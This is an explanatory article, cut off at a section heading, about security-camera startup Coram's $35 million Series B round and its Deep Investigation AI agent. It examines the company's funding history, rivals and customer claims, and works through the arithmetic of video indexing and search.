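# Coram's $35 million funding round and its plan to turn security cameras into AI investigators

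## How security camera systems work, and what an AI agent adds

On 11 June 2026 Coram, a California company that connects an organisation's existing security cameras to AI software, announced it had raised $35 million from venture investors. In *We’ve Raised $35M to Build Autonomous Agents That Protect the Physical World*, co-founder Jain (2026) says the money is for software agents that investigate incidents on request, and for a sales force to sell them.

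The deal was a Series B venture round. In a venture round, a young private company sells new shares to investment funds, which hope to sell them later for much more. A Series A is normally the first large round, for a company with a product and some early customers. A Series B comes next, usually to pay for expansion.

Coram's software works with equipment that many organisations already own, and most of what the company promises makes sense only if you know how people use that equipment now.

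### From the camera to the screen

Suppose twelve tablets go missing from a locked storeroom at a school. A technician counted them there at noon on Friday, and at seven on Monday morning the shelf is empty. The school has 60 cameras, including one in the corridor outside the storeroom.

These are IP cameras, or network cameras, which send digital video over a computer network. Older "closed" analogue systems make it harder to share live video with police or an ambulance crew, according to *Digital Video Quality Handbook Appendix* (Surfaro, Syed and colleagues, 2018), a guide for the US Department of Homeland Security. A single cable often carries both power to the camera and video from it, over distances of up to about 100 metres.

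The video then goes to a recorder. A small site can buy a network video recorder, a ready-made box with its own storage. A larger site will want a video management system, software that records, stores and plays back video from many cameras. *A Guide to Network Video Surveillance Systems for Security Professionals* (Ramirez and Harty, 2024) notes that many of these systems can handle hundreds or even thousands of cameras, and that the software can run on the customer's premises, in the cloud or both. Somebody also has to decide how many days of video to keep and buy enough disks to store it. When the disks fill up, the recorder normally writes over the oldest footage, so if nobody notices a theft for two months, the video of it may be gone.

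Most of the video goes unwatched. Ben Fisher, who studies school security at the University of Wisconsin, Madison, told Prothero (2025), in *Security Cameras Are Everywhere in Schools. Do They Work?*, that schools have traditionally used cameras "in a forensic way," going back to the recordings after something happens. In Fisher's example, staff found a student's lost textbook by looking back through the video for the last moment the student had it.

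To search the recordings for the tablets, the technician has to open the corridor camera, set the time to Friday noon and play forward. The gap is 67 hours long, so watching it at sixteen times normal speed takes a little over four hours. That covers only one camera, and the other 59 recorded nearly 4,000 hours between them over the same weekend. Once she spots someone with a heavy bag, she has to work out which camera that person passed next and start again there.

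Nobody seems to have good measurements of how long it takes to search footage in real buildings. Surfaro and colleagues put the response time of forensic work at "hours to days" and describe people sifting through video for a single event. Campus Security Today's *How AI Is Improving Response Times* (2026), a trade article that reads like marketing, gives hours or days for an ordinary incident and weeks for a complicated one. These ranges are plausible, but they are impressions, so any claim that software has cut hours to minutes relies on a vague starting figure.

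Some of the delay comes from problems with the cameras and their labels rather than from searching footage. The school security consultant Kenneth Trump told Prothero that administrators often complain of cameras that are broken, blurry or aimed at a wall. Labels on cameras and monitors can be so unhelpful that staff cannot tell which part of the school they are looking at. Better software might get around the poor labels, but it cannot recover what a camera aimed at a wall never recorded.

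### Doors and visitors

The storeroom in the example has a badge reader. It is part of the school's access control, meaning the electronic locks and readers and the log of who opened which door and when. The reader identifies the badge, and a separate device called the door controller releases the lock. The front desk keeps a separate record of visitors.

In 2021–22, 97 percent of American public schools controlled access to their buildings during school hours and the same share required visitors to sign in and wear badges, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. Security cameras were used in 93 percent. These figures cover a wide range of equipment, since a school can control access with a locked front door and a buzzer. In a vendor's survey reported in May 2026 by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, only 19 percent of schools had a digital visitor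 system, and 17 percent relied on a pen-and-paper sheet.

The door log is a great help with the tablets. It lists five openings between Friday noon and Monday morning, so the technician can skip most of the 67 hours and go straight to five moments. Each of them still takes work:

- The log is in one program and the video in another. Surfaro and colleagues found in 2018 that most cameras, alarms and door systems still stood alone, and Ramirez and Harty warn that some video management systems do not connect to door controls at all.
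- The clocks may disagree. If the door system runs four minutes fast, the video at the logged time shows an empty corridor.
- A line in the log identifies a badge and says nothing certain about who was holding it. The owner may have lent it, or held the door for somebody else, which security staff call piggybacking.

The technician also has a visitor sheet, which shows that a contractor signed in at ten past three on Friday to mend a projector. It doesn't show his face or his route through the building, so she must find him on the entrance camera, note what he was wearing, and look for the same clothes in the corridor footage. Each step is easy, but there are many of them, and she has to remember the results or write them down as she moves from one screen to the next.

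Connecting cameras to other security systems removes some of the work even without an AI agent. Police1's *Cameras, connections and real-time data* describes schools whose systems pair each door opening with a nearby camera, so an officer immediately gets a picture of whoever came in. Part of the value Coram advertises comes from this kind of integration, and a buyer comparing products would want to know how much.

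### Four kinds of software

The simplest video software sends motion alerts. It compares successive frames and sends an alert when enough of the picture changes. On Friday evening the school gets three alerts: one when the cleaner walks down the corridor at six, one when a draught lifts a poster, and one at twenty to eight when somebody leaves the storeroom with a bag. All three look the same on the technician's phone. The corridor is rarely still during the school day, so motion alerts are mostly used at night and on weekends. Surfaro and colleagues describe a campus delivery area where the camera's motion detector runs only after hours.

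A detector for a fixed set of objects is more selective. Its developers train a model on examples of particular things, such as people, vehicles or guns, and the model then flags those things in new video. The same approach works for some events. Coram offers detectors for firearms, slips and falls, and workers without protective equipment. In the tablet case, a person detector ignores the poster but flags both the cleaner and the thief. A gun detector correctly flags nothing. The school can detect people carrying tablets this way only if a vendor has chosen to build a detector for that.

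Detectors can also help operators search recordings later. Ramirez and Harty explain that many modern cameras tag what they record, including the colour of a person's clothes, so an operator can search for someone in a red shirt and blue jeans between 3:00 and 3:30 and find them in seconds. But the operator can only search by tags the manufacturer provided.

Plain-language search removes that restriction. The technician types "person carrying a stack of tablets" and gets a list of clips that seem to match, even though nobody trained a tablet detector. Campus Security Today gives the example of a search for a "person on football field between 12 a.m. and 4 a.m." Coram also sells this kind of search, and says in *AI Video Search for Security Cameras* that it returns matching clips from all of a customer's cameras in seconds, each with its camera and time. The technician still has to check the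 clips, since one may show a teacher with a pile of books. If the thief put the tablets in a rucksack, she has to think of that and search again. She also has to check the door log and visitor sheet separately.

An AI agent takes over that next step. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using the results of each step to choose the next search or tool. The technician asks who took the tablets and where they went. The agent might start with the door log, find the five openings, search the corridor video around each one, and rule out those where people left empty-handed. It might then check the remaining time against the visitor records, look for the same clothing on other cameras, and write a timeline with clips attached.

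Coram reserves its agent, Deep Investigation, for questions that need "research rather than a lookup". Jain describes it as working through months of video, door logs and visitor records across hundreds of cameras and sites. One sample question in Coram's *Deep Investigation* is whether anyone loitered in the stairwells during dismissal last Friday. To answer it, the software has to determine when dismissal was, which cameras cover stairwells, and how long a student has to stand around before it counts as loitering. With a search engine, the user makes those decisions, but an agent makes some of them out of the user's view unless the report spells them out. A mistake at an early step, such as picking the wrong door opening, can then produce a coherent timeline of an innocent person's movements.

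Coram uses the word "agent" more loosely than this. Its website also lists firearm and fall detection under "Physical AI Safety Agents", though a detector for a single kind of event does not plan searches.

### Investigating the past and watching the present

Guidance for designers of camera systems has long distinguished between responding to an event as it happens, such as a gun at the school gate, and investigating one afterwards, such as the missing tablets. The Department of Homeland Security's *Digital Video Quality Handbook* (2013) separates live observation from forensic review, and from recognition tasks such as reading licence plates, because each makes different demands on the cameras. Surfaro and colleagues add that a live response takes seconds to minutes, while an investigation takes hours to days.

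Coram sells both an AI investigator and gun detection. The investigator, Deep Investigation, comes with every subscription to Coram's video product and answers questions about recordings. Gun detection is an add-on that customers license for each camera. Coram says the software watches live video for visible firearms, checks several frames before confirming an alert, and sends a clip to the school's chosen contacts within seconds. Customers who also buy the company's emergency product can have the same event lock doors, notify staff and call the police. The Next Web's *Coram raises $35M to turn security cameras into autonomous AI investigators* points out that Coram sells the two on one platform, and it is easy to treat evidence about one as evidence about the other.

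Alarms and investigations fail in different ways. An alarm runs on every licensed camera all day, so even a low error rate adds up to many errors, and whoever receives an alert has very little time to question it. Some vendors therefore use human verification, in which a person reviews each alert before it goes out. *AI in School Security* (Igbonoba, 2025) describes how this works at VOLT AI, a competitor of Coram. When the software flags a possible threat, an employee watches a few seconds of video from before and after, then decides whether to alert the school or the police. An investigation starts only when somebody asks for one, and that person can check the clips before acting. Its errors do harm more slowly, though a wrong answer about which student was on the stairs could still lead to a punishment.

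Fisher sees school cameras moving from forensic use towards live detection, with implications researchers do not yet fully understand. With its new agent, Coram is betting on the older, forensic use. But the two uses overlap, since a Coram customer can find a person in old footage and, in the same conversation, set an alert for that person's return.

### Counting mistakes

Precision and recall measure how well a detector or a search works. Precision is the share of its alerts or results that are correct, and recall is the share of the real events that it finds.

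Suppose people enter the storeroom corridor after hours 10 times in a month. A person detector sends 20 alerts, and 8 of them are for real entries, each a different one. Precision is 8 out of 20, or 40 percent, and recall is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. The other 12 alerts are false alarms, also called false positives. If the school asks the vendor to make the detector less sensitive, then next month, with another 10 entries, it might send 6 alerts, 5 of them correct. Precision would rise to 83 percent and recall would fall to 50 percent. Vendors can usually raise either number by letting the other fall, so a buyer learns little from seeing only one.

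Precision is also much easier for a customer to check than recall, because staff can look at each alert and see whether it was right. To measure recall, they need to know about all 10 entries, including the ones that produced no alert, so somebody has to watch the whole month of video or stage the events. Igbonoba reports that a Texas school district using VOLT received weapon alerts for a toy gun at a basketball game, a theatre prop sword and a colour guard rifle. The district could count these false alarms, but they don't show how often the system would miss a real gun.

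The same gap affects an agent's answers about the past. If Deep Investigation replies that three students loitered in the stairwells on Friday, a deputy head can check by opening the three clips. If it replies that nobody did, there is no clip to check, and the answer's reliability depends on how rarely its searches miss loitering students.

Even a correct alert can be unwanted. In a customer story from Coram, a staff member at Coral Academy recalls getting a firearm alert when a police officer walked onto the campus. The officer's gun was presumably real, so the alert counts towards precision, and the school offered it as proof that the product works. A school with an armed officer on duty every day might tire of such alerts within a week.

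## The funding round and what Coram, its investors and its customers report

Ansa Capital and Battery Ventures co-led Coram's $35 million Series B. Ansa is a new investor in the company, and Battery led its Series A in January 2025. UP.Partners, 8VC and Mosaic Ventures also took part. Coram says the round brings its total funding to $66 million.

The lead investor in a venture round usually negotiates the share price and often gets a board seat. Allan Jean-Baptiste of Ansa joined Coram's board, marcodemeireles writes in *Coram.AI*, a newsletter from inside the firm. Three of the five firms in the round, Battery, 8VC and Mosaic, already owned part of Coram. They know its accounts better than outsiders do and chose to invest more, but they also gain on paper whenever a new round raises the share price.

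Coram declined to share its valuation, according to Business Insider's *Coram Raised $35 Million to Turn Security Cameras Into AI Detectives* (2026). The valuation depends on how much of the company the investors got for their $35 million. A tenth would make Coram worth $350 million, and a quarter would make it worth $140 million. Chowdhury (2026), in *He came to America with $200 and a one-way ticket*, calls Coram a "$66 million AI startup", but $66 million is what investors have put in, and the company could be worth much more. The Next Web says Coram has "$66m in the bank", but Coram has probably spent some of that, because nearly half came from earlier rounds and it has had staff to pay since then.

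Coram plans to spend the money on products and on selling them, and has not published the split. For products, Jain lists AI, the computers that Coram installs in customers' buildings, and the agent platform. Coram will more than triple its sales organisation, according to the Ansa newsletter, and Jain wants recruits who love everything "from cold calling to closing", especially people with athletic backgrounds. CIO Influence, a trade site that ran what appears to be Coram's press release, attributes the hiring to demand outpacing the team, though the cold calling may mean that Coram still has to seek out customers.

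Chowdhury reports that Coram had about 200 employees by December 2026. If each costs $150,000 a year (a guess, and perhaps a low one for AI engineers in California), the annual payroll is $30 million, which the Series B alone would cover for 14 months. Coram also has revenue, but at that size it needs either continued sales growth or another round fairly soon.

### From self-driving cars to security cameras

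Ashesh Jain, the chief executive, studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi and earned a doctorate in computer science at Cornell, where he worked on robots. According to Chowdhury, one of the lab's robots got its knife stuck while cutting a carrot and kept pressing harder until the knife flew across the room, nearly hitting the researchers. Jain later worked as an engineering leader at Zoox, a self-driving car company, and led the autonomy team at Lyft's self-driving division. Peter Ondruska, the chief technology officer, has a doctorate in robotics from Oxford. He co-founded Blue Vision Labs, a computer-vision startup that Lyft bought in 2018, and later headed AI research at Lyft. After Toyota acquired Lyft's self-driving division in 2021, he led research at Toyota's Woven division.

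Coram and its investors emphasize this background. Jain argues that software that helps a car read a scene and act before anyone gets hurt can protect a building in the same way. The jobs are partly similar, since both require software to pick out people and objects quickly in live video on a computer of limited size. But a self-driving car's engineers choose its cameras and know exactly where each one points, while Coram has to work with whatever cameras a customer installed years ago. A car's software also mostly has to predict the next few seconds, whereas Deep Investigation has to find something in months of recordings and connect it to a door log. The founders' careers are therefore better evidence that Coram can build a decent live detector than that its agent reaches correct conclusions.

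Mosaic Ventures' *Why we invested in Coram.ai*, an undated post by an early backer, says the pair worked on several ventures together after leaving Lyft in 2021 and began work on the Coram product only in the year of the post. Chowdhury lists a failed business model and hundreds of investor rejections among Jain's setbacks. The company may well be older than its camera business, which may explain why sources disagree slightly about its age. Business Insider dates its founding to 2022, which fits Jain's "four years ago", but BounceWatch's *Coram AI*, a database entry, has 2022 in one field and 2021 in another.

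In January 2025 Coram AI announced a $13.8 million Series A. Battery led the round, and 8VC and Mosaic invested again. Marcus Ryu, a Battery partner who had co-founded the insurance software company Guidewire, joined the board. At the time Coram sold only video security, with plain-language search, alerts for brandished guns, licence-plate reading and face recognition. It named two customers, Middletown Unified School District in California and PCC Community Markets, a grocer in Washington State. It also advertised "virtual security guards capable of interpreting complex activities over long timespans", the idea behind Deep Investigation, nearly a year and a half before that product launched. Coram has since added access control, visitor management and emergency management.

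### The other $17.2 million

The Series A and Series B add up to $48.8 million, which is $17.2 million less than Coram's stated total. Coram didn't explain the difference in either funding announcement.

Most of it probably came from a seed round, which a startup raises before its Series A. BounceWatch lists two seed rounds, one of $1 million in November 2021 from a single investor it does not name, and one of $15.5 million in August 2023 with Mosaic and 8VC among the backers. Mosaic's post confirms that both firms invested early but gives no amount.

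| Date | Round | Amount | Investors named | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Seed | $1.0 million | None | BounceWatch |
| August 2023 | Seed | $15.5 million | Mosaic, 8VC | BounceWatch |
| January 2025 | Series A | $13.8 million | Battery (lead), 8VC, Mosaic | Coram AI |
| June 2026 | Series B | $35.0 million | Ansa and Battery (co-leads), UP.Partners, 8VC, Mosaic | Jain |
| | Total | $65.3 million | | |

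That comes within $0.7 million of Coram's figure, and rounding could account for most of the difference. Another database entry, Startup Intros' *Series A funding round for Coram AI raising $14M in January 2025*, lists Coram's total after its Series A as $30 million, which also fits. Such databases often copy from one another, so their agreement is weak support. Coram's own total is better support because it leaves a gap of about the right size. Coram may also have had other early backers. Air Street, an investment firm, lists Coram in its portfolio, but Coram didn't name it in either announcement.

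If the August 2023 figure is right, the seed round was larger than the Series A that followed, which is unusual. Investors would have put in $15.5 million around the time the founders were starting on the camera product, so they would have been backing mainly the two founders.

### The case for using cameras that are already there

Coram's investors think its best commercial idea is to use the cameras customers already have. *Video AI Enhancing Physical Security While Preserving Privacy* (Ryu, Hoeksema and Mattei, 2025), written for Battery when it led the Series A, says that organisations in the United States have about 85 million security cameras and delete most of the footage unwatched. A company that can use that footage without replacing any cameras has a very large number of possible customers.

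The worldwide figures are much less reliable. Coram's Series A announcement put the number of cameras outside China at more than 500 million, while Mosaic, also making a case for Coram, put it at more than a billion. The difference doesn't matter much for a startup with 1,500 sites, since even the smaller market is far more than it could serve.

Coram can connect its on-site appliance, the computer that records and analyses the video, to the cameras a buyer already has. The school with 60 cameras and the missing tablets shows why this might appeal to buyers. If a new camera costs $600 including installation, a vendor that requires its own cameras would have to charge the school $36,000 before providing any software. With Coram, the school might try the system in one building first. A school that bought new cameras last year and would never replace them now is also a possible customer.

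This approach makes the engineering harder. Ryu and colleagues point out that dozens of manufacturers make cameras with incompatible signals and specifications, and that processing video from dozens of cameras at once takes a lot of computing. Coram also has to work with any blurry or badly aimed cameras already in the building. If an agent misses something because of a bad camera, the customer may blame the agent.

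Mosaic saw another opportunity in American pressure against Chinese cameras, including those made by Hikvision, which Mosaic said had been the top seller of the previous five to ten years. I doubt this pressure helps Coram as much as Mosaic implied.

An organisation that has to remove its Hikvision cameras must buy new ones anyway, so that is when a vendor selling cameras and software together has its best chance of making a sale.

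A school that drops Coram keeps its cameras, so leaving costs it less than if it had bought them from its software vendor. Mosaic expected Coram's data to help it keep customers. Coram had trained its search index on about 10 million images from customers, and Mosaic thought this would become a "moat", an advantage that competitors can't easily copy and that grows with every new customer. But the same reasoning favours the company with the most cameras, which is unlikely to be Coram.

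### Rivals

Investors value Verkada, the best-known of the newer camera companies, at $5.8 billion, according to Business Insider. The two companies are hard to compare directly without a valuation for Coram, but Verkada is clearly much bigger. Hackers who broke into Verkada's systems in 2021 reached more than 150,000 customer cameras, while Coram would have 90,000 today if its 1,500 sites had 60 cameras each. Business Insider also names Avigilon, which belongs to Motorola Solutions, and Eagle Eye Networks as competitors.

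The Next Web contrasts Coram with incumbents that largely sell cameras and dashboards and offer little autonomy. That may be fair to the older companies, but Coram also has newer competition. The day after Coram announced its round, *The Machine That Watches Everything* (Rothman, 2026) profiled Ambient.ai as the maker of a platform that "thinks like a security operator". In August 2026, *Ambient.ai unveils agentic physical security*, on the trade site SourceSecurity.com, covered new features to help security teams monitor, investigate and operate. A buyer who wants an AI investigator therefore has at least two companies to compare, and could ask both to answer the same questions about the same week of video.

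Deep Sentinel, like Coram, reuses old cameras, and says it can connect almost any security system to its network. It combines AI with live human guards who watch the video and step in. It also raised a Series B, for $15 million, according to Intel Capital's *Deep Sentinel Secures $15 Million in Series B Funding*. Guards are expensive, and Deep Sentinel presumably needs more of them as it adds customers. Coram's investors hope software will be cheaper to expand.

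Business Insider places Coram in "physical AI", a category that covers AI for systems acting in the real world. It cites figures from the data company PitchBook showing that venture investment in robotics and physical AI grew from around $4 billion in 2019 to $26 billion in 2025, and passed $23 billion in roughly the first half of 2026. Coram's round is about 0.15 percent of the 2026 figure. The "physical AI" label probably didn't hurt Coram's fundraising, but it fits the company loosely, since its software mainly analyzes video and logs, and its most physical function is locking doors.

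### Growth without a starting figure

Jain told Business Insider that Coram's revenue had grown fourfold and its customer base had tripled since the Series A. The two funding announcements were 17 months apart. If the figures cover that period, revenue grew about 2.7-fold a year.

Coram has not said what its revenue was at the Series A. If it was $1 million a year, it is now $4 million, or about $2,700 for each of the 1,500 sites, which would make Coram a small company with a promising product. If it was $5 million, it is now $20 million, or about $13,300 a site, which would make Coram an established supplier. Coram also hasn't said whether the revenue includes one-off equipment sales or only subscriptions.

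If revenue quadrupled while the number of customers tripled, the average customer pays about a third more than before. Larger organisations may have signed up, existing customers may have bought the door and visitor products that Coram added after the Series A, or Coram may have raised its prices.

Coram's figure of more than 1,500 sites is the most concrete of the claims, but it is easy to misread because one customer can have several sites. Lakepointe Church has eight campuses, which Coram could reasonably count as eight sites. Ansa's newsletter refers to "hundreds of customers". If there are 300, each has five sites on average, and Coram had only about 100 customers at the time of the Series A. A site might be a high school with 200 cameras or a shop with four. Chowdhury gives the same figure in December 2026, six months after the announcement. Growth may have stalled, but the article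 more likely repeats the June number.

Coram's growth shows that a fair number of organisations thought its software worth paying for, but it is limited evidence that the software works. A school that has never had a gunman on its grounds, for example, can't judge from experience whether the gun detector would catch one. The renewal rate would be better evidence, because customers who renew have used the product for a year or more before paying again. Coram published no renewal rate with either funding round.

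None of this growth came from the agent. Coram was only introducing Deep Investigation in June 2026, so the customers behind the fourfold increase had bought ordinary video search, live alerts and door controls.

### Promises about the future

In the announcement, Jain reports results but also predicts that every physical space will eventually run hundreds of agents in the background, and that these agents will make security and operations teams "10x more effective". The Next Web calls both predictions "projections, not proof".

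For the second to be true, a security manager who works 40 hours a week would have to do the same work in four, including walking the site, training guards and talking to upset parents. If she now spends 10 hours a week searching video and logs, software that eliminated all of that searching would still leave her with 30 hours of work, making her a third more productive. A tenfold gain is far more believable for the searches alone, which would then take one hour instead of 10. Jain did not say which he meant.

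The target of hundreds of agents may be easier to reach than it sounds, because Coram also calls its firearm and fall detectors "agents". A large campus with several detectors on each camera might already have hundreds by that definition. But Coram has shown no customer running hundreds of programs that plan and carry out their own investigations.

Jain also told Business Insider that every building will have robotic security, with Coram's software working alongside robot dogs and perhaps humanoids. Coram's current products are far from this.

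Jain's claim that work which took hours "now happens in minutes" is different because it is about the present, so it could be checked by timing staff on the same set of investigations with and without the agent. Coram's press release makes a larger claim, that investigations of "hours or weeks" come down to minutes. Coram published no such timings with its announcement, and it did not publish the precision or recall of any product. Its own investors consider these measures important. Ryu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that false positives and false negatives "are dangerous and can threaten privacy".

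### Three customers

Jain offers three customers as proof that the combination is working.

The most interesting example is Hershey's Ice Cream, a 125-year-old creamery. Jain writes that the company used to stop production and throw away entire batches whenever a metal detector on a production line went off, but that its staff now find "the exact moment of risk" in minutes and no longer write off a whole run. Presumably they review the video to see when something could have fallen into the mix, and discard only what the line made after that. If so, the savings could be considerable. The creamery could easily measure them by comparing the number of batches thrown away in the year before Coram and the year after, but neither company gave those numbers. It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from AI, since the metal detector already gives the time of the alarm and an ordinary video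 management system lets staff view the line at any time they choose.

Stephen Hoffer, the creamery's IT director, says that with Coram "there is no live person required to watch footage all day". He doesn't say whether anyone did that before. Zach Waite, the creamery's vice president of production development, calls Coram one of its best investments in food and employee safety. Waite is closer to the production line than Hoffer, so his praise is stronger evidence, but he gives no figure to support it.

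Salem High School "swapped antiquated cameras" for weapon detection and plain-language search, in Jain's words, and staff now type a few words instead of spending hours reviewing hallway footage. Assistant principal Bonnie Reedy says it has "revolutionized" how the school keeps its campus safe. By Jain's account, the school seems to have replaced its cameras, so it is an odd example for a company whose selling point is that customers don't need to. That also makes it hard to attribute the improvement to Coram's software, because sharper pictures would help an assistant principal identify a student in a hallway with any software.

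Lakepointe Church in Dallas kept its existing cameras. Jain writes that the church uses Coram to protect more than 30,000 congregants on eight campuses, along with the 150 families who use its food pantry each week. These numbers show the size of the church, not how well Coram works. Bill Crowsey, the church's director of information technology, says Coram is easy to deploy and has made the church more efficient. He also praises its AI features, but he mentions no incident that Coram helped to prevent or solve. His remark about deployment is probably the most useful, since his job would give him direct knowledge of it, and it supports the claim that Coram works with old cameras.

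Testimonials like these are good evidence that organisations use Coram, that people there are willing to attach their names to it, and that they use it for more than catching thieves. They are poor evidence of what a typical customer gets, because Coram chose whom to quote. If it had 300 customers and only one in twenty were delighted, it would still have 15 happy customers to choose from. It needed only three, and had no reason to quote dissatisfied ones.

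Two of the four people quoted run IT departments. They know whether the system was easy to install and whether it keeps running, but they may not be the people who search the footage after a fight. None of the four describes using Deep Investigation, although Jain introduces the three customers directly after describing it.

Records that Coram did not help write would be more informative. Public school districts such as Middletown Unified normally approve large contracts at open board meetings, and the meeting papers often include the price, the number of cameras and any competing bids. A later vote on renewal might include a staff report on how the system performed.

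### A question in French

Ally Warson of UP.Partners told Business Insider about her team's visit to Coram's Sunnyvale office during the fundraising. The software was already running on the office's security cameras, and Jain invited her to ask it something in any language. She asked in French for everyone who had entered that morning wearing white shoes with a blue stripe. The software translated the question into English and brought up pictures of her team walking in.

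This is better evidence than a scripted demonstration, because Warson chose the question and Jain presumably could not have prepared for it. She also knew part of the right answer, so she could tell that the software had found the people it should have. It's impressive that the software picked out a stripe on a shoe, a detail few manufacturers would think to offer as a search tag.

The test also consisted of only one question, so a system that gets half of such questions right would pass it half the time. Coram chose the building and the cameras, and probably few people had come in that morning. A school might have 1,500 students arriving in the same half hour, many of them in white shoes. Warson doesn't mention whether the search also returned anyone with the wrong shoes. She went on to invest, so she gains if Coram does well. An investor who had watched the search fail might not have invested,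 and would have had no reason to tell Business Insider about it.

Her question was also a lookup, in which the software had to match a description against one morning's video from one office. Coram was already selling this plain-language search in January 2025. The software did not have to consult a door log, decide what to search for next or write a report.

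## How the software gets from camera footage to a written report

Deep Investigation has to do all of that with far more video than one office records in a morning. Suppose the principal of a high school with 100 cameras asks it for every fight on campus in the past month, with faces blurred so that she can show the clips to the school board. Coram documents in fair detail how video gets from the cameras to its appliance and what the user gets back, but it has published much less about how the agent decides what to look at. Intel and NVIDIA have described similar systems, which fills part of the gap, and simple arithmetic rules out some ways the agent could work.

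### Getting video out of the cameras

Coram Point, the on-site appliance, is a network video recorder with an extra processor for AI. It needs no monitor or keyboard. Coram says that it starts up when plugged in and finds the cameras on the network by itself, and that users do everything else in a web app.

A recorder can find cameras on a network because most camera makers follow ONVIF, a set of shared specifications for connecting cameras, recorders and software. More than 30,000 products have passed ONVIF's conformance tests, according to Waters in *ONVIF & RTSP Explained*, a guide on Coram's website. When a recorder searches the network, an ONVIF camera responds, and the two devices set the resolution, frame rate and compression format. The recorder can also send the camera commands to turn or zoom.

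RTSP, the Real-Time Streaming Protocol, only lets a recorder request a camera's video from a known address. Coram requires each camera to provide an RTSP stream in one of two common formats, H.264 or H.265. ONVIF is optional, but without it the technician has to type in the camera's address and may not be able to steer the camera from Coram's app.

Coram's claim to work with any IP camera is therefore nearly true, but Waters explains that some closed systems, including Verkada's and Cisco Meraki's, can send an RTSP stream only while the camera's own licence is active. A school that bought Verkada cameras could add Coram, but it would have to keep paying for the Verkada licences too.

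The appliance has at least two network ports. A school can connect its cameras to one and the internet to the other, so that nobody outside can reach a camera directly. This does not affect what the appliance itself sends out. Schools with strict network rules can also stop the appliance from scanning for new cameras, an option Coram added in July 2026, according to its *Product Release Notes* (2026).

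### A month of video from 100 cameras

One hundred cameras running for 30 days record 72,000 hours of video. Someone watching it at normal speed for 40 hours a week would need nearly 35 years.

The amount of storage depends on how heavily the cameras compress the picture. At 4 megabits a second, a reasonable rate for a sharp image, each camera produces half a megabyte every second:

100 cameras × 30 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.5 megabytes = 129.6 million megabytes, or about 130 terabytes

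Coram lists one model of Coram Point that takes up to 16 camera streams and holds up to 20 terabytes. The school would need seven of these boxes, or fewer of a larger model. Sixteen cameras recording at 4 megabits a second each would fill one in 29 days, but Coram says the model supports 30, 60 or 90 days of recording. Storing 90 days would require lowering the average to about 1.3 megabits a second per camera, with a softer picture, fewer frames, or gaps in the recording when nothing moves. A school that chooses longer storage may therefore give the agent worse video.

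Sending all of this footage to the cloud would take a constant 400 megabits per second of upload capacity, which is more than many schools have. Recording on site avoids the need for that capacity.

It doesn't solve the problem of looking at the video. To answer one question from one school, a vision-language model examining just one frame a second would have to process 259 million frames. At a tenth of a second each, that would take one copy of the model 300 days. Coram promises answers in minutes, but finishing in ten would take 43,200 copies running at once.

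So the agent can't process the month's footage itself. Other software has to do most of that work as the video comes in and save a record the agent can search.

### Building the index

Waters says that object detection, number-plate reading and plain-language search all run on the appliance. Users can see the detection results in the phone app, where coloured bars along the timeline mark when a camera picked up people, vehicles, faces or motion, according to Coram's May notes. Each bar must correspond to a database entry, something like "camera 41, person, 12:07:15 to 12:07:52". The entry must also include the person's position in the picture, because the app can crop a thumbnail to that person.

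The software turns separate frames into an entry like this by tracking, which links detections of the same person from one frame to the next. Without tracking, a student filmed standing in a corridor for a minute at 15 frames a second would produce 900 detections instead of one entry.

Following the student to the next camera is harder because she disappears for a while and then reappears from another angle. Coram's tool for this, Journey Path, joins "confirmed matches" from several cameras into one video, according to Coram's *AI Security Camera System for Schools and Businesses*, and the user confirms them as the video builds. An agent working alone would have to decide whether two figures in grey hoodies are the same student. Coram hasn't explained whether Deep Investigation makes that decision itself or leaves such matches for the user to check.

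An entry that records two people in a corridor doesn't show whether they are fighting. To determine that, the software needs a description of what the picture looks like, but Coram's documents give little detail about this step. *Introduction to Discover*, Coram's help article for its plain-language search, advises users to try broader words if nothing comes up but doesn't explain how the software matches words to pictures.

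Coram almost certainly uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent images or text. Intel's *Video Search Overview* describes a system built on them, NVIDIA uses them too, and they would fit Mosaic's description of a search index that Coram trained on customers' images. Developers train a model on many pictures with descriptions until it produces similar embeddings for a picture and the words that fit it. The software can then compare a typed question with millions of clips without examining the video again.

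Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the question "students fighting" becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0). To compare it with a clip, the software multiplies each number by the number in the same position in the clip's list, then adds the results. If each list is scaled so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1, as here, identical lists score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

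| Clip | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Two boys punching each other | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| Two friends hugging | (0.48, 0.8, 0.36) | 0.86 |
| An empty corridor | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

A cutoff of 0.9 would keep the fight and drop the hug. It would also drop a real fight that scored 0.8 because a pillar hid half of it.

An index like this takes up little space. With one embedding for every five seconds of video, the school's footage for the month produces about 52 million embeddings. If each has 1,000 numbers of two bytes, the total is about 104 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of the video.

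The developers also have to choose how much video each embedding covers. NVIDIA's *Semantic Search* describes a tool that uses one embedding for a whole clip, while the tool in NVIDIA's *Visual Search* compares the question with individual frames and returns a clip if any frame matches. NVIDIA recommends the frame-by-frame tool for distinctive things that appear briefly, such as a stop sign. Fights are hard for both tools to find. In a single frame, a raised fist may look like a high five, and in a 30-second clip, one second of shoving may hardly affect an embedding that mostly represents students walking to class. NVIDIA also mentions searching model-written captions of the clips, which works only if the caption mentions the shoving.

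Coram hasn't published which of these it uses or how often it samples the video, and both strongly affect what the agent can find. If the appliance indexed one frame every five seconds, a three-second scuffle would fall between two frames 40 percent of the time. A search for fights would then miss it, however the agent worded the query, even though the recording on the disk would still show it.

Something like this has happened with number plates. Coram's May notes list a fix for plates that "were previously missing" from search results, though the cars had presumably been in the recordings all along. That month Coram also began filtering out low-quality plate readings to avoid false matches, which will occasionally remove a reading of the car somebody is looking for.

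An agent can sometimes work around a gap in the index if another record points it to the right time. In the case of the missing tablets, the door log listed five times to check, so the agent could view the video around each one even if the index had nothing useful there. A request for "every fight in the past month" doesn't come with a list of times to check.

The index also has to match the video still on the recorder. Until July 2026, Coram's analytics page could show a detection after the recorder had erased the video behind it. Coram now hides those detections so that users don't see results they can't check. As a result, a school that keeps 30 days of video can't get useful answers about a fight that happened six weeks ago.

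### From a question to a list of searches

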